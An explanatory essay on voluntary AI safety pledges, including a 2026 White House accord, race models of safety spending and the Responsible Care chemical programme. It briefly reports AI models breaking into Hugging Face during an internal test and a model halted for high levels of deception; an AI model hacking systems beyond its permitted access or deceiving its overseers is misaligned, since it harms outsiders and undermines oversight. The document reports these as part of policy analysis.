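# Voluntary AI safety rules, the firms that ignore them, and regulatory capture

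## Voluntary AI safety commitments and the case against relying on them

A voluntary AI safety commitment is a public promise by an AI company to test, guard or limit its systems in ways the law does not require. Since 2023 the United States government has relied largely on such promises to manage the risks of frontier models, the most capable AI systems at any given time. Critics argue that this approach penalises companies that spend on safety, leaves the others unconstrained and lets the industry shape or postpone the law. Others argue that compulsory rules would mostly shield the largest companies from competition.

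### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

In the most prominent recent American example, President Donald Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the one-page Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House on 29 September 2026. Trump, who wants federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence", published it as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The company signers were Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

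The meeting followed several accidents that summer. In July OpenAI revealed that during an internal test its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic, Google and Meta later disclosed incidents of their own, according to Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026).

The accord asks each company for four "layers of controls and audits". The long extracts in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* set them out as follows:

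1. Internal controls. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use, with attention to cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also ensures that they do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team. Its job is to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any fault.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator, who assesses the same controls independently.
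4. An independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from everyone above and sees that the company deals with what they find.

The companies also promised to meet regularly to establish safety standards.

Connor Martin negotiated agreements with companies as deputy director of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a federal body that can attach enforceable conditions to foreign investments. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, he observes that the signers "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers. A government lawyer would strike both words from the kind of agreement Martin negotiated, because nobody could ever show that a company had broken a commitment worded that way. Martin found "will" only where the companies promise to hold their meetings. Near the end, however,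 the signers declare more firmly that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". A regulator who wanted to treat the accord as a promise to the public would probably start with that line.

The document is 308 words long by the count in AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a blog post hostile to the large laboratories, and it contains no deadline, named auditor or penalty. Kumari noted in *US AI accord* that it also does not establish a government-appointed auditor or a single method of testing. In Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*, Luiza Jarovsky, a specialist in AI governance, objects that "alignment" and "robust internal controls" have no definition or measure. The law professor Kimberlee Weatherall adds that companies may define safety on their own terms.

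A company can satisfy the wording of the outside audit clause by hiring an evaluator of its choice, agreeing with the evaluator on what to examine, and sending the report to its own board. None of the four layers requires it to publish the findings or to hold back a model because of them. Sanger (2026) read the clause more generously, as a promise to embed outside experts who could blow the whistle during development, but the published wording covers only "independent assessments".

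Sources disagree about how much of this was new to the companies. AI Central's author thinks that every signer already had all four layers in place. Rugaber and colleagues reported, more cautiously, that the companies were already taking some of the steps in some form or had promised them before. The cautious version fits better with the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a comparison of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. Its assessors found in July that company safety policies sometimes lacked genuinely independent audits. If so, the outside auditor is the layer where the accord asks for real change and where a company has most to gain from loose wording.

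Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, praised the companies for "accepting responsibility" for their products. Zuckerberg told reporters it was "a start". Senator Elizabeth Warren called self-regulation "a recipe for disaster".

### The promises that came before it

The accord had a close precedent in the voluntary commitments that President Joe Biden secured from seven companies in July 2023. TechTarget lists them as Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection; Apple joined a year later. The companies agreed to test their systems for security flaws, internally and with outsiders, and to report publicly on the systems' capabilities and limits. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), issued for the second round in September 2023, also commits companies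 to developing a watermark or similar marker for the sound and images their systems generate, with an identifier of the service or model that made them.

The 2023 text was longer and more specific than the 2026 one, and its commitments would hold until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Tech Policy Press' *How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count* included the objection that the commitments were vague on accountability, enforcement and timelines, and companies later kept them unevenly. Ben Buchanan, who helped write the pledge, told Sanger that the Biden administration knew at the time that pledges would not be enough, and that Biden therefore followed up with an executive order. Trump overrode the order. The government's testing unit survived under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants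 to Vet AI Models* describes how it works through "voluntary agreements" with developers.

The next commitments came at the international AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and others promised to assess the risks of their frontier models before and during training and again at deployment. This pledge went further than the American one in a single respect, because it could lead a company to abandon a model that it could not build or deploy safely. ITPro put this point in its headline, *Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, and Google just promised to halt AI development*.

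Alongside these joint pledges, companies published their own safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when they find them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and a company piloted the first framework that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve. Among the early frameworks METR examined, three already stated an intention to explore oversight by third parties or boards, so two of the accord's four layers had been in writing for some time. The Future of Life Institute's assessors judged that the 2026 versions were fuller but still had "weak teeth", since some lacked numerical thresholds or a clear statement of who decides. They also noted that the revisions came as legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union approached.

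The last step before the accord was an executive order of 2 June 2026, which set up a voluntary programme to vet "covered frontier models" for cybersecurity risks. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the order authorises compulsory licensing or approval before release. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) treats this as the end of the idea, then current in Washington, of an AI equivalent of the Food and Drug Administration. Industry helped draft the review framework, which the White House had still not published in September, when a group of organisations asked for its release in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). After the Hugging Face break-in, Nvidia, Microsoft, SpaceX, Palantir and dozens of other companies announced another voluntary safety alliance. The consumer group Public Citizen immediately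 objected in *AI Cybersecurity Incidents Show Self-Regulation Can’t Work*.

The signatories change from one scheme to the next. Amazon and Microsoft signed in July 2023 but not in 2026, although Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos and representatives of Microsoft attended the White House meeting. xAI signed the 2026 accord but was not among the seven companies that signed in July 2023. A company that did not sign may not have refused to, but no company's commitments under one scheme carry over to the next.

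### Self-regulation, free riding and capture

A street of restaurants illustrates the main terms of the debate. Suppose several diners fall ill and customers start to stay away. The owners agree on kitchen rules, inspect one another's fridges and hang a certificate in the window. This is self-regulation, in which firms or their trade association write, monitor and enforce the rules themselves. One owner never buys the new fridge the rules require, but his customers return too as the street recovers its reputation. He is free riding, which means benefiting from other firms' spending on safety (through public trust and the absence of a new law) without paying for it.

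Now the town council passes a hygiene law. This is a binding requirement, one that applies to every kitchen whether or not the owner agrees, with fines for violations. But suppose the council let the two biggest restaurants draft the law. They might require nothing beyond what their kitchens already have, or make the rules so expensive to follow that the small cafés close. Either would be regulatory capture, in which regulation is steered towards the industry's interests and away from the public's.

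The restaurant comparison fails in one respect. A diner who gets sick knows which restaurant to avoid, but Hugging Face was the victim of a test inside OpenAI and could not have protected itself by taking its business elsewhere.

### The case for voluntary measures

The clearest argument for voluntary commitments is speed. A US federal agency normally has to publish a draft rule and consider public comments before the rule takes effect. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *What the Headlines Get Wrong About Trump’s AI Plan* criticises industry standards but concedes that they could change faster. Congress is slower than the agencies. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball reported House Speaker Mike Johnson's view that technical progress had made an earlier congressional report on AI obsolete and that consensus remained "elusive".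 International agreement takes longest. Sanger recalls that the Biden White House needed about 18 months to get China to accept one sentence on keeping the decision to use nuclear weapons in human hands. By contrast, the six companies signed the accord roughly two weeks after Amodei published an essay calling for slower development.

The libertarian Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026) defends the accord mainly for its flexibility. It argues that rules written in advance tend to prescribe too much, and that a licensing system would put the government in charge of who may audit. Under the accord, a company chooses its own auditor and has to show a specialist that its processes are sound. The paper sees this free choice of auditor as the main attraction, while critics are troubled by it. The disagreement comes down to whether an auditor whom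 the company pays, and can replace, will report bad news, and nothing in the accord bears on that question.

Defenders also argue that frontier models are hard to understand from outside, and that the people who understand them best mostly work for the companies. Trump said that it was very hard for somebody to come in and "get into these models". This is a reasonable argument against having a regulator write detailed engineering rules, but a weaker one against compulsory audits, because the accord already depends on outside evaluators who know enough to judge a company's controls, and a law could use the same people.

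Finally, a voluntary scheme can serve as a trial run for a later law. The signers wrote that in time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and the tests that companies run in the meantime leave records that regulators can use. The Cato Institute adds that courts might treat the accord as the industry's standard of care, which they use to decide whether a company was negligent. The American record gives this argument limited support so far, since three years after the 2023 pledge the federal government obtained another pledge that was shorter and less detailed.

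Voluntary promises have some legal force. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer-protection agency, can act against companies that deceive the public, and a company that announces a safeguard and then quietly drops it may have done so. Tech Policy Press' *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer* made this argument in 2023, and the Cato Institute made it again in 2026. Two things weaken the argument. It is harder to prove that a company broke a vague promise, which is why Martin's point about "believe" and "should" matters. Duball also noticed that when Trump named the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he mentioned the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA but not the FTC.

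Some writers take a middle position, in which companies could still write the rules but the rules would need an enforcer. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that self-regulation needs binding enforcement or federal oversight as a regulatory backstop, meaning a public authority that can punish firms when self-regulation fails. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, borrows a model from finance, where an industry body writes binding rules under government supervision.

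### Three claims against relying on them

Critics of voluntary commitments often treat three separate claims as one. Each could be true even if the others are false, and each needs different evidence.

**A firm that spends on safety when its rivals do not loses ground.** Martin argues that a company has a business reason to move money, staff and computing power from capability to safety only if the extra safety work brings in at least as much as the capability work it replaces. The accord does not change that. Thomas gives the example of Anthropic, which gave up a guarantee about new model releases and explained that unilateral commitments made little sense with competitors "blazing ahead". Huang took the contrary view at the White House, telling his audience that "safety is how trust is earned", as Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. If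 customers do pay for trust, the careful firm recovers its costs. Companies also sometimes accept the loss. In the days before the signing, OpenAI stopped work on a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it showed high levels of deception. That proves a company can make the sacrifice once, under intense public attention, but leaves open whether it could afford to do so repeatedly while its rivals did not.

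**Firms that decline are not constrained.** The Cato Institute, which favors the accord, concedes this. It is unclear what would happen to a new frontier laboratory that had not signed. Companies that adopt a safety measure at least risk embarrassment, and perhaps FTC action, if they break their word, but non-adopters have made no commitments to break. This gap does little harm while a handful of signers build nearly all the most dangerous systems, but it widens as more companies learn to build them. Smaller companies also have a grievance, because they had no say when the six wrote standards that may one day govern them.

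**A voluntary system gives the industry influence over the law that might replace it.** Brandie Nonnecke of the University of California, Berkeley, told Tech Brew (2023) that the 2023 signers wanted to help develop "the test by which they will be graded". The accord gives its signers two such opportunities, because they will meet regularly to establish standards and the text already proposes turning its four layers into law. Martin adds that the president's signature could be read as a hint that antitrust enforcers, who normally watch meetings between competitors closely, would ignore these. In *The empty national AI policy framework*, Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, writes that the question is whether the rules come from those who hold the power or from democratic institutions.

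The companies' conduct in September 2026 complicates this last claim. On 9 September, three weeks before the signing, Lehane (2026) announced in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI wanted mandatory national safety requirements and would support state laws until Congress acted. Amodei had asked for regulation of every American frontier company, with outside audits and permanently embedded evaluators. Both companies then signed something much weaker. A critic of self-regulation can take this as evidence that the calls for law were insincere. AI Central argues nearly the opposite, that the companies do want a law modelled on the accord because they have already built what it would require, while smaller developers would face the full cost of catching up. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, has likewise described the laboratories' safety campaign as an attempt to lock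 competitors out. The two suspicions predict different behaviour once a bill is introduced. A company that is stalling will try to delay the bill, while one that hopes to burden its rivals will want it passed on terms close to its own practice.

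## How paying for safety alone can cost a firm its market position

Whether a careful firm loses market position to a careless one depends on the size of a few sums of money. A hypothetical market with two firms illustrates them.

### Two firms and one safety measure

Each of the two firms earns 100 a year and decides whether to adopt a safety measure, such as a round of outside testing before every release. The measure costs the adopter c = 10. If its rival skips the measure, the adopter also loses sales worth s = 20 to that rival, which can release sooner or charge less. Each firm that skips the measure lowers both firms' income by h = 15, because accidents become more likely and customers trust the whole industry less.

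The table gives the first firm's income in each case.

| | Rival adopts | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| Firm adopts | 90 | 55 |
| Firm skips | 105 | 70 |

An adopter that faces a non-adopter earns 100 − 10 − 20 − 15 = 55, while the non-adopter earns 100 + 20 − 15 = 105. If neither adopts, each firm earns 100 − 15 − 15 = 70.

Skipping earns a firm 15 more than adopting in both columns. More generally, skipping is more profitable whenever c + s is greater than h. A firm that skips saves the cost of the measure and avoids losing sales, but bears the 15 that its own accidents cost. The rival's accidents cost the firm the same whatever it decides, so they don't affect its choice. Both firms reason this way and end up with 70 each, when they would have had 90 each if both had adopted. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

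A public promise to adopt the measure doesn't change the payoffs in the table, but a penalty above 15 for skipping it makes adopting more profitable whatever the other firm does. With a fine of 16, a firm facing an adopter earns 90 by adopting and 89 by skipping, while a firm facing a non-adopter earns 55 by adopting and 54 by skipping. The fine has to apply to every firm that skips, because if it applies only to firms that promised to adopt, the most profitable choice is to promise nothing.

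Buyers can have the same effect as the fine if they move their purchases to the careful firm. When Jensen Huang told the White House audience that safety earns trust, he was in effect claiming that they do, which would make s negative. If s is −10, adopting the measure beats skipping it by 15 in both columns. With these numbers, adopting is better whenever s is below 5, because a firm's own accidents already cost it 5 more than the measure does. Free riding can survive even when no sales move. If the measure costs 20 and s is zero, skipping pays by 5, since the firm saves 20 and suffers only half of the 30 in damage that it causes.

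The table leaves out harm to outsiders, so its figures would be the same even if a careless firm's accidents cost people outside the industry 200. Hugging Face was such an outsider when OpenAI's models broke into it. The two firms may also both prefer to neglect safety. If h were only 4, each would earn 92 if both skipped safety and 90 if both adopted it.

The table describes a single decision, but firms that compete year after year can threaten to drop the measure as soon as a rival does. A firm that skips the measure then earns 105 once and 70 in every later year, instead of 90 every year. Adopting is the better choice if the firm values next year's income at 43% or more of this year's. The threat works only if each firm can see whether the other is using the measure.

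### When being first matters most

Frontier companies compete partly for yearly sales and partly to be the first to build much more powerful AI. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of the race to be first. Each team has a capability between zero and a ceiling, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The project then succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise ends in disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

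Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level slightly, its chance of winning rises by the size of the cut divided by μ. Winning is worth more than losing by the team's safety level times e, the enmity between teams. With n teams, the cut also adds risk in the one case in n when the team would have won anyway. The two effects balance at a safety level of μ/(e × n). If μ is 1, two bitter rivals (e = 1) each choose a safety level of one half, so the race ends in disaster half the time. With five bitter rivals, it ends in disaster 80% of the time. Two rivals with half that enmity choose full safety.

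Knowing more about capabilities makes the race more dangerous in most cases. For two bitter rivals with μ at 2, where cutting corners helps less, the formulas give no risk of disaster if neither team knows any capabilities. The risk is 33% if each knows only its own capability and 42% if each knows both teams' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to cut corners on safety.

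This result is troubling for voluntary schemes that ask companies to disclose what their models can do, but it depends on a race in which everyone moves once. No team can respond to a rival's decision, and no regulator or customer takes part. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead models two firms that develop a technology over time. Each can stop for good at any moment, and the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits depends on how far the leader has gone. While the risk is low, each firm keeps going whatever its rival does, as in the table above. Once the risk is high enough, each would rather stop if the other stops too. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei expressed that preference at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, where both favoured a pause if every competitor paused.

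In this model, firms that immediately see each other's decisions stop by a definite point. If firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, racing until disaster can become self-sustaining, because a firm that stops gains nothing from a rival that hasn't noticed. The outcome also depends on whether each firm believes its rival would ever stop. If that trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At middling levels of trust, better monitoring can do harm for a while, since each firm then loses little by waiting for the other to stop first.

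The two papers disagree less about openness than they seem to, because they study different kinds of information. Armstrong and colleagues look at knowing how strong a rival is, which lets a team judge when to gamble, while Fudenberg and Koh look at knowing what a rival has decided, which makes it safer to hold back. An outside audit could supply either kind. However, the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's paper can only continue or stop, so the result does not directly apply to a company that keeps building while spending more on safeguards.

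### What one careful laboratory gives up

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the position of a laboratory that slows down alone. In the paper, three laboratories each divide their computing power among safety, customers and research on stronger models. Reaching stronger models earlier improves a laboratory's odds of winning a large commercial prize, and a catastrophe at any one laboratory destroys the value of all three.

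A laboratory accepts one more month of delay only if the month removes enough risk to repay it. Under a common rule that binds everyone, the month has to lower the cumulative hazard by 0.25 percentage points, which just covers the cost of getting the money later. A laboratory that races demands far more:

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

Here N is the number of laboratories, r the monthly discount rate, κ the advantage from a month's head start, and π the prize's share of the industry's value. With Gan's figures, the sum is 3 × 0.25 + 7.5 × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3 percentage points, which is 33 times the common rule's requirement. The first term is larger than r because each laboratory counts only a third of the hazard it adds. Most of the total comes from the second term, which reflects the fear of losing the prize.

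If one laboratory cuts its research to the level that would be best for all three, its rivals cut theirs only from 50% of their computing power to 35%. The risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, compared with 6% if all three had followed the same rule. Gan's formulas imply that the careful laboratory would finish about four years after the others, and that its chance of the prize would drop from one in three to roughly one in eighty. A laboratory that held back less and finished only a year behind two tied rivals would still have a 17% chance.

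Gan applies the model to the September accord and concludes that it would not slow the race, because it leaves each company free to choose its speed. The audits could lower risk by increasing safety work, but the companies would offset some of the benefit by racing harder. If all three raised the safety share of their computing power from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall only from 75% to 54%.

These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not estimates for real companies. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed the racing speed and then chose the strength of competition that would produce it, so the calculation cannot prove that competition drives real laboratories. When the starting risk is 25%, the racing laboratory's requirement falls to about seven times the common rule's. Gan also leaves income from customers out of the laboratories' decisions,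 which excludes any reward for being trusted.

### Promises with and without penalties

A pledge might solve the problem if breaking it carried a penalty. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, using a simulated population of 100 developers who meet in pairs and tend to copy whichever strategy earns more. In each round of development, a safe developer pays a cost and advances at speed 1, while an unsafe one pays nothing and advances at a higher speed, such as 1.5. Whoever finishes first takes a large prize, but an unsafe winner may lose everything in an accident.

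Two unsafe developers reach the prize sooner than two safe ones, and at this speed they are better off as long as the accident risk is below about 33%. But an unsafe developer who meets a safe one takes the whole prize, so unsafe behaviour spreads by copying whenever the risk is below about 78%. Between about 33% and 78%, the developers end up in a race that leaves them all worse off than if they had all been safe.

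Han and colleagues then let each pair sign a pledge before starting. The pledge takes effect only if both sign. If a signer breaks it, either the partner or an outside institution slows that signer down. A partner that retaliates also loses some speed. A developer who declines to sign can race unsafely without penalty.

In much of the middle zone, the strategy that spreads is to sign the pledge, keep it, punish signers who break it, and race unsafely against anyone who refuses to sign. Refusing then brings no head start, because the signers speed up too. When punishing others harms the punisher too much, some developers sign and cheat. Below 33%, a penalty on all unsafe development would hold back work that is beneficial in the model. Under the pledge, developers avoid this by declining to sign, which is the "escape from over-regulation" in the paper's title.

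Both sides of the debate can cite this result. It supports the Cato Institute's preference for letting companies opt in, but the benefit depends on penalties, and the September accord has none. The outcome across the population of developers also looks milder than it would be for one careful company, because firms using the successful strategy protect themselves by abandoning safety whenever a rival doesn't opt in.

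The assumption about accidents matters even more. In the underlying race model, from *To regulate or not* (2019), only the unsafe developer bears the risk. Careless development at risks below 33% can count as good for everyone only under that assumption, since nobody outside the race gets hurt. As more developers join the race, the zone in which safety prevails without any pledge also shrinks and eventually disappears.

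In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested whether people behave as these models assume by having 338 participants play a similar race in pairs. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an unsafe choice one and a half. The unsafe choice also paid more immediately, but it carried a growing chance of a setback if the player won or tied. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

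The researchers had predicted that a higher maximum risk would make players more careful, but raising it from 60% to 90% made no significant difference. Neither did the players' general attitude to risk. Instead, players who had fallen behind tended to choose the unsafe option more often than those ahead. When a player was level and had just played safe, a rival's unsafe choice multiplied the odds of an unsafe reply by about 1.8. These patterns fit the idea that careless rivals lead careful ones to take more risks, but Fernández Domingos and Han looked for them only after their registered predictions had failed, so a fresh experiment would have to confirm them. Company boards may also behave differently, since they have more time to think than players do between rounds.

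### When customers pay for safety

None of these races includes customers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which one company supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers or it is fined. Both the supplier and the agencies can spend money on extra safety training, which makes such accidents rarer.

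Here competition pushes the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it expands and takes sales from the others. In the two-firm example, this means s is negative. The size of the effect depends on how many agencies there are and how similar their services are. Under Tsoy's formulas, with three agencies and a similarity of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, a cut in accident costs is worth about 1.7 times as much to the agency that achieves it as to the industry as a whole. But fiercer competition can reduce total spending on safety, because it leaves the agencies with less profit to spend.

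The supplier is in a weaker position because its safety work benefits every agency at once, but it recovers only what it can bargain for in fees. If it charges a subscription and has half the bargaining power, it collects half the gain and so may spend too little on safety. In the model, a minimum safety standard raises this spending, but a very strict one may drive the supplier out of the market or lead agencies to do without AI.

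Tsoy's model excludes catastrophic risks, assumes that regulators enforce their rules perfectly, and gives the supplier no competitors. This limits what it can show about frontier companies, which resemble the supplier but have competitors. The model's favorable result also depends on the careless business paying for its own accidents. An agency has no such reason to prevent harm to strangers who can't sue it or take their business elsewhere.

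### The Pentagon dispute

In 2026 Anthropic lost a large customer over its limits on military use of its Claude models. In February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei to lift the restrictions or lose a $200 million contract. Anthropic refused to drop two of them, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. It had worked with the military since June 2024 and was the first frontier company to put its models on the government's classified networks.

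On 4 March Anthropic received a letter designating it a supply chain risk, a label the government had historically reserved for foreign adversaries. No other AI company, including Chinese ones, had faced an equivalent sanction, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security*.

The direct commercial damage was narrower than the designation's name suggests. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, wrote that it covered only customers' use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the department, and that the vast majority of customers were unaffected. The department itself had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models by mid-June, Fortune (2026) reported. It promised its forces "a diverse suite of AI capabilities" from several providers instead, a description that does not identify which companies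 gained the work. The share of workflows moved also does not show how much revenue Anthropic lost. A federal court in California ruled on 27 August that the designation was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, an investor research page. The ruling concerned the designation, and a customer that has moved its work elsewhere may not bring it back.

The episode shows that s can be positive, because one very large buyer wanted fewer limits and went elsewhere when it could not have them. It is weaker evidence about the cost of safety spending, because Anthropic's refusal took no staff or computing power away from research, and the loss came from a government that could punish a supplier in ways an ordinary customer cannot. The state in effect fined the adopter, whereas fixing the two-firm market would take a penalty on the non-adopter. Anthropic kept the limits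 this buyer objected to, but shortly before the designation it had dropped the central pledge of its safety framework, citing competitors, as The Next Web recounted. That pledge might have slowed its research.

### The price of safety work

There is much less evidence about ordinary spending on safety. Gan's starting figure of 5% of computing power for safety is an assumption. OpenAI presumably lost a good deal of computing time when it decided in September to stop work on GPT-6.1 Astra, but the value of that time depends on what the company could have sold. Checks before release also take time, which hurts a firm in a market where a new model may lead for only a few weeks.

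Experts tend to think that competition puts cautious firms at a disadvantage. The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), warns that companies that invest heavily in reducing risks may fall behind their competitors, and finds limited evidence on how well voluntary measures work. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 specialists to rate 24 AI risks. Competitive dynamics, a race that leads developers to release unsafe systems, came joint first for expected severity, at 3.49 out of 5. On average, the specialists gave it a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organisations carried on as usual, and a chance below 10% with practical safeguards in place.

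The panel was judging how dangerous a race would be, not how much a careful company loses in one. None of these works compares the revenue or market share of AI companies that spent more and less on safety. A fair comparison would be hard because there are only a handful of frontier companies, and they differ in much besides their safety budgets.

### Anthropic in November 2026

The most obvious counterexample is Anthropic, which spends visibly on safety. Despite that spending and what the Pentagon had taken away from it, the company still had the top-ranked public model on 17 November 2026, when the independent tester Artificial Analysis placed Claude Fable 5.2 ahead of OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra.

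The example of one leading company, Anthropic, cannot settle whether paying for safety alone weakens a firm's market position, because nobody knows how far ahead it would have been had it put the same people and chips into capability. Some safety work may also help a company compete, since training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it more useful to customers. It may even be the lead that allows the safety spending. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race, when every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity between teams, so a team with a large lead can be more careful. A company that fell behind and still kept up its safety spending would be a harder test of the theory.

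The same difficulty applies to the delay that Amodei announced on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei, who had called in September for the whole industry to slow down, said that no incident had prompted the decision. Smaller-scale research continues. As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

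In Gan's model, falling six weeks behind two level rivals would lower a laboratory's chance of winning the prize from 33% to about 31%. The real setback may be much smaller. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, probably in part because smaller-scale research continues. On that estimate, the delay did little harm to Anthropic's position, and it also gave everyone else very little extra time.

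Another of Amodei's measures may cost Anthropic more. The company has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. In the meantime, customers can buy whatever its rivals release.

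## Firms that sign up without changing what they do

A company that finds careful development expensive can still sign a voluntary safety agreement, take credit for it and carry on much as before. Some of the simulated developers in Han and colleagues' model did this once punishing cheats reduced their partners' own payoffs too much.

A scheme without penalties is open to two kinds of abuse. The first is adverse selection, in which the firms with the worst practices have the most reason to join, just as the restaurant owner with the dirtiest kitchen on a street gains the most from a certificate that makes every kitchen look alike. The second is symbolic compliance, in which members follow the rules only on paper, like a restaurant that fills in the fridge log every evening without checking the thermometer.

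King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compare a shared standard to a smoke screen. Without one, firms would each respond to public pressure a little differently, and outsiders could use those differences to identify the bad firms. Membership hides the differences. It also protects a firm that has an accident, because the firm can cite the standard as evidence that it followed accepted practice. A careless signer of the September accord could use the same defense in court.

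Other scholars believe that a scheme can control its members without formal penalties. Members can shame a laggard even in private, since chief executives dislike seeing their company ranked last in front of their peers. Regular contact can also change what managers regard as normal. And members can learn from one another, needing no pressure to adopt a better method when it saves money. King and Lenox reasoned that these influences should help the worst firms most, so members should improve faster than non-members. If members are using the standard to hide poor performance, they should improve more slowly.

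### Responsible Care

The best-studied case is the US chemical industry. Public opinion turned against chemical companies in the 1980s, especially after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and most people did not distinguish one company from another. In October 1989 the industry's main trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

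The programme had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices. The codes told firms what to do but set no targets for results. The pollution code, for example, asked for an "ongoing reduction" of waste without giving an amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could have met it by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and its chief executive signed the result, but no outsider had to check it. One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel persistent offenders but had never done so, and antitrust law limited how far competitors could punish one another.

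King and Lenox could test the programme because US law already made factories report their toxic emissions every year. They followed 3,606 factories belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its danger, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each factory's total with what they would expect for its size and industry.

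Members were larger, better known and more dependent on chemicals than other firms, as one would expect of the companies with the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. They were also dirtier than similar firms and worked in dirtier lines of business. The comparison dates from the programme's first year, when the association's existing members adopted it together, so it is weak evidence of adverse selection. King and Lenox found no evidence that dirty firms rushed to join over the next six years or that clean ones left. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier than they were.

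After 1990, members improved more slowly than non-members. The programme may have made them complacent, or the members may have been firms that would have improved slowly anyway. Membership had no significant effect in a stricter fixed-effects model, which removes lasting differences between firms by comparing each firm only with itself. However, that estimate is based on limited evidence, because it depends on firms that joined or left during the period, and membership grew only from 130 firms to 160.

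Meanwhile, the industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. Non-members reduced their emissions faster after 1990, while members continued at about their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to the firms outside it. If so, it did some good, but mostly at companies that never joined.

### Members compared with similar non-members

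In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to separate the effect of joining from the kind of firm that joins. The programme will look less effective than it is if firms join because they struggle to cut pollution and want help, and more effective if they join when they meant to clean up anyway. They also distrusted the production figures that King and Lenox had used to estimate factory size, since a plant whose output fell by a fifth might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80.

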